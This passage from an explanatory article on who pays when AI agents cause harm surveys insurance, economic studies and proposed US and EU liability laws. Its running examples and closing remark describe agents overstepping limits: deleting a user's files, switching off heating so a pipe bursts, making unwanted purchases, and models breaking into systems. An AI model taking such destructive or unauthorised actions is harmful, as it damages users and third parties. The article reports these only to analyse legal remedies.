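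These exclusions are optional, and it was still unclear in July 2026 how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, although some might charge a higher premium instead. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are more often excluding AI than expressly covering it. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover it.

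An insurance exclusion can improve safety if the deployer has enough money to pay for its mistakes, because the deployer then bears losses that an insurer would have covered. It may reduce safety if the deployer has little money, because a company that can't pay has little reason to fear a claim and no longer has an insurer asking about its safeguards.

A few companies sell policies written specifically for AI. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the startup Armilla was offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. By the same logic, it might pay nothing to a deployer whose AI agent kept making its usual five mistakes per 1,000 purchases. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025 and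 ties its insurance to a safety standard and audits of AI agents. The standard and audits give the insurer much of the information it needs to reward deployers for adding a confirmation step.

Both companies sell insurance to businesses. If a user's contract limits the deployer's liability to $20, the deployer's insurance doesn't raise that limit.

### Evidence from other industries

AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured how liability affects their safety over several years. Economists have studied other products, with mixed results.

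*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines whether compensation makes users careless. It uses the age cutoff in a 1994 American law that exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. It estimates that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% after the exemption applied, and finds that pilots and owners took more precautions, such as flying less at night.

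This is good evidence that compensation can make users less careful, but the effect is likely to be smaller for AI agents, because pilots are trained and control the aircraft throughout the flight, while a layperson types an instruction and may not see what the agent does next. The study also provides little evidence about how liability affects the design of new products, since manufacturers could not redesign aircraft they had built 18 years earlier.

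American workers' compensation provides some evidence in the other direction. It makes employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and many employers with worse injury records pay higher insurance premiums. Michael Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace death rates would have been at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. The system resembles strict liability with an insurer that can see the results of its customers' precautions. This would be harder to achieve for AI agents, because employers must report serious injuries, while a deployer may never learn that its agent bought the wrong ticket.

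Liability can also affect innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Viscusi and Moore found that low and moderate liability costs went with more spending on research and new products, while very high costs went with less. At the average level of liability in their sample, the effect was a 15% increase in research intensity. The study doesn't show what level of liability would be moderate for an AI company.

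A study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examines a case closer to the relationship between model developers and deployers. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Model developers might similarly refuse to let small deployers use their models to control people's homes. However, they would have more to lose than DuPont did, because deployers are an important source of their income, whereas implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business. Developers also have far more influence than DuPont had over how the finished product behaves.

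Reviews of the wider evidence differ on how much liability improves safety. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that studies haven't shown that liability significantly improves product safety, perhaps because companies already fear losing customers and have to follow safety regulations. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that weak evidence of an effect doesn't prove there is none, and that product liability also holds companies accountable to the people they injure. Viscusi (2012) calls the record mixed. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz concluded in the 1990s that tort law deters some accidents but fewer than economists' models predict.

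Even Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be worth its cost where market forces and regulation are weak. Both are weaker for AI agents than for cars or aircraft, because users can't compare error rates and few rules require safeguards before an agent spends someone's money. Publicity can also lead companies to add safeguards. Replit and Railway both did so after Lemkin and Crane complained, without a court order. But both men had large audiences, and someone with an unwanted $400 purchase probably doesn't.

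## Proposed laws and how each would change who pays

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. But under existing American law, the creators often aren't liable. For example, they might have to pay for the neighbour's ceiling, but probably not for the ticket to Oregon. Bessent's remark, taken literally, is therefore an argument for changing the law.

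Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Many crimes require intent, and negligence and vicarious liability require someone to have been at fault. If every company was careful and the software still caused harm, the victim may have nobody to claim from. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes closing this gap by giving AI agents legal duties of their own, so that a company could be liable when its software breached one.

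At a Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, though he said state tort law and the FTC could already deal with some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). It is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do, according to Ben Hayum, a researcher quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

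The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors of the federal bills below will probably have to reintroduce them.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity.

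The bill has separate standards for operators and developers, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their AI agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. The standard for developers is close to negligence. Before the bill came out, Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design, which would be harder for claimants to prove.

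The bill would give website owners a clearer claim against developers, which they need after the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's software as the user's tool. It would not change who pays in the three examples, because the users had given their AI agents access to the accounts, the laptop and the heating. The neighbour might have a claim if the agent had exploited a flaw in the thermostat to reach the boiler. Even then, a wet ceiling might not count as damage or loss, because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the existing Act's definitions of those terms focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files.

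### The CLAIM Act and liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm their AI agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care.

This would help the neighbour a great deal, because they would no longer have to prove that better training would have prevented the burst pipe. They would probably only need to show that the agent turned off the heating and the pipe froze. The developer would owe the $12,000 and could then press deployers to add temperature limits, either by requiring the limits in its contracts or by charging more to deployers that lack them.

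The draft may not help users who are harmed when an agent acts on their instructions. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the beneficiaries more broadly, as people harmed by AI systems. If Wu's description is right, the wedding guest and the bookkeeper would get nothing, though the bookkeeper's client might have a claim if lost income counts as harm. There's a reasonable case for limiting claims to third parties, since they can't choose a safer product or word the instruction better, but ordinary users can't do much of either.

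Other proposals would reserve strict liability for disasters. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the people who do them must pay for the harm however careful they were. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model state law on this basis. The law, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It wouldn't cover any of the three cases, because running a boiler isn't comparably dangerous and $12,000 of water damage isn't a catastrophe.

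### The AI LEAD Act

The federal bill that would do most for ordinary users is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It defines AI systems as products, which would end the uncertainty that *Garcia* left. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares it to letting parents sue the maker of a defective toy car. But the bill goes much further than ordinary product liability because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury".

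Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative. A product's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that it never designed its agent to delete photographs.

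In the Portland case, the user could argue that the agent should have shown "Portland, OR" before paying. A deployer would reply that a plane ticket isn't dangerous. The user has a good answer, because the bill's test is whether a better design would have reduced the risk of harm, and harm includes losing money.

The bookkeeper could claim the $3,000, and the deployer's $240 cap would probably be unenforceable. The bill bars terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. It also lets courts award legal fees, so a small claim might be worth a lawyer's time. The client's position is less certain because the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals and public attorneys general.

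The neighbour could claim the $12,000 by pointing to the missing temperature limit. But the bill's definition of "deployer" is drafted too broadly, which could hurt the family. It covers anyone who operates an AI system, including for personal use, so it includes them. The company that built the agent on another company's model would probably count as a developer. Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify a product or deliberately misuse it, but if the developer is insolvent, a court may hold the deployer liable "to the same extent". Read literally, this could make the family pay for a bankrupt startup's defective product even if they weren't careless. The sponsors presumably had businesses in mind, and could fix this by excluding consumers.

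Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by defence lawyers, objects that the bill relies on findings about chatbot deaths before any court has decided who was liable for them. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, but this matters little here because an AI agent's misreading is more naturally a design defect. A more serious objection, which also underlies the economic loss rule, is that a single mistake can cost many strangers money. The bill limits such claims mainly by requiring that the defect be a "proximate cause" of each loss, which is a vague test.

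The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a product liability bill for states. It would treat the model developer as a manufacturer and void contracts that shift the developer's liability to smaller companies. That would help a small deployer whose customers lost money because of a fault in the model. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict such contract terms.

### Federal laws that would override state law

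Most of the rules that could help an American victim are state law, so a federal statute that overrode them could leave the victim worse off. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that it would remove accountability and put nothing in its place. He was responding to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, who argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. Frazier's concern is reasonable, though American carmakers already face 50 states' product liability laws.

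The leading House draft would leave most of this law unchanged. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says they had not yet formally introduced it. Rozen (2026) reports that the draft would stop states from passing laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. Hujber notes that it also preserves common law remedies and laws of general application. The neighbour could therefore still sue for negligence, and a state's ordinary consumer protection statute would still apply. However, the federal law might override the ARCH Act in a state that adopted it.

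In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties, which wouldn't compensate users for their losses.

A Senate draft is harder to assess because the senators had published no text as of mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws. If "state AI laws" means only statutes written for AI, little would change in the three examples. If it also covers negligence claims against AI companies, the neighbour could lose the best route to compensation and get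 nothing in return.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override some state AI rules but create new claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* says developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harm, including property damage. That would help the neighbour, and perhaps the bookkeeper if a court treated files as property.

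### The directive that Europe abandoned

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault under each country's own law, without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's mistake, provided that was reasonably likely. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

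The neighbour loses little from the withdrawal, because the new product liability directive covers the flat and has similar rules on evidence. The withdrawal matters more for losses that directive excludes, such as the client's unpaid invoices, but the abandoned proposal would have helped with these only in countries that compensate purely financial losses. French law generally does when someone was at fault, while German law usually doesn't. The wedding guest would have gained even less, because French law generally makes people who have a contract sue under it. The guest could have used the proposed rules against a separate model developer but not against the deployer.

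### Insurance, safe harbours and a shield for users

In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and to require them to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance would mainly help the neighbour. If the deployer was insolvent in a state with several liability, its insurer would pay the $7,200 that the neighbour would otherwise lose. But liability insurance covers only what the deployer legally owes, so it wouldn't refund the Oregon ticket.

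The main objection is that insurers can't price the risk. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, says unpredictable failures make it hard to judge what was foreseeable and what caused a loss. The objection is more convincing for an AI agent that attacks a hospital's computers than for one that causes burst pipes, which home insurers have priced for decades.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. In 2025 the nonprofit Fathom backed a California safe harbour bill, SB 813, which in its original form would have given certified AI companies a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. Companies would know in advance what to do, and a standard could require useful steps, such as setting a minimum temperature for heating.

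But when a certified agent still floods the flat, the neighbour loses the claim against the company and may turn to the family. Private certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. The AI LEAD Act is a better compromise because it lets a court consider a company's compliance with safety regulations and still find its product defective.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would protect developers but not deployers, and would give no immunity for recklessness, NBC News reported. Her office argues that developers shouldn't face unlimited risk when trained professionals use their tools. A layperson who asks an agent for a cheap flight is not a trained professional.

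Pearson (2026) would instead shield end users from negligence claims, because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for users to judge. The family would no longer owe its $1,200 share of the neighbour's loss, or risk paying $8,400 if the deployer went bankrupt. However, the neighbour could no longer sue the family for negligence, and families usually have home insurance. The shield would be much fairer if the companies had to carry insurance.

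### A right to undo what an AI agent did

None of these American bills would give users a general right to reverse an AI agent's transactions. The National Consumer Law Center comes closest to advocating one, since it wants payment law's error procedure to cover consumers' own mistakes. A statute could go further and let users cancel any purchase their agent made without their approval, perhaps within 24 hours of receiving a clear notice. The wedding guest would then get the $620 back without having to prove a defect, carelessness or a lack of authority.

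Sellers would object that they'd be paying for someone else's mistake, and that people would use AI agents to reserve seats they might not want. The statute could address the first objection by requiring the deployer to cover the seller's loss. If the airline resold the seat for $500, the deployer would owe it $120, and would have a reason to show users the full destination. Limits on repeated cancellations could prevent some of the abuse.

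A similar rule for files could require deployers to keep them for 48 hours after an agent deletes them, as Railway now does. The photographs could then be recovered if the bookkeeper noticed in time, but no similar rule could reverse the damage from the burst pipe.

### Everyday losses and catastrophes

Of these proposals, only the AI LEAD Act and a right to undo would clearly apply to a small financial loss that began with the user's own instruction.

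| Proposal | Oregon ticket | Deleted files | Neighbour's flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | No | Only if the agent hacked something, and perhaps not then |
| CLAIM Act | Probably not | Perhaps the client's loss | Yes |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if the design was defective | Yes, if the design was defective | Yes, if the design was defective |
| ARCH Act | No | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Only what the deployer owes | Yes, if the deployer is liable but can't pay |
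| Right to undo | Yes | Yes, if the user notices in time | No |

Legislators have concentrated on hacking and catastrophes partly because AI companies spent 2026 disclosing break-ins by their own models, and a single break-in can lead to a Senate hearing. Legislators may never hear about unwanted $620 tickets, even if there are thousands of them.
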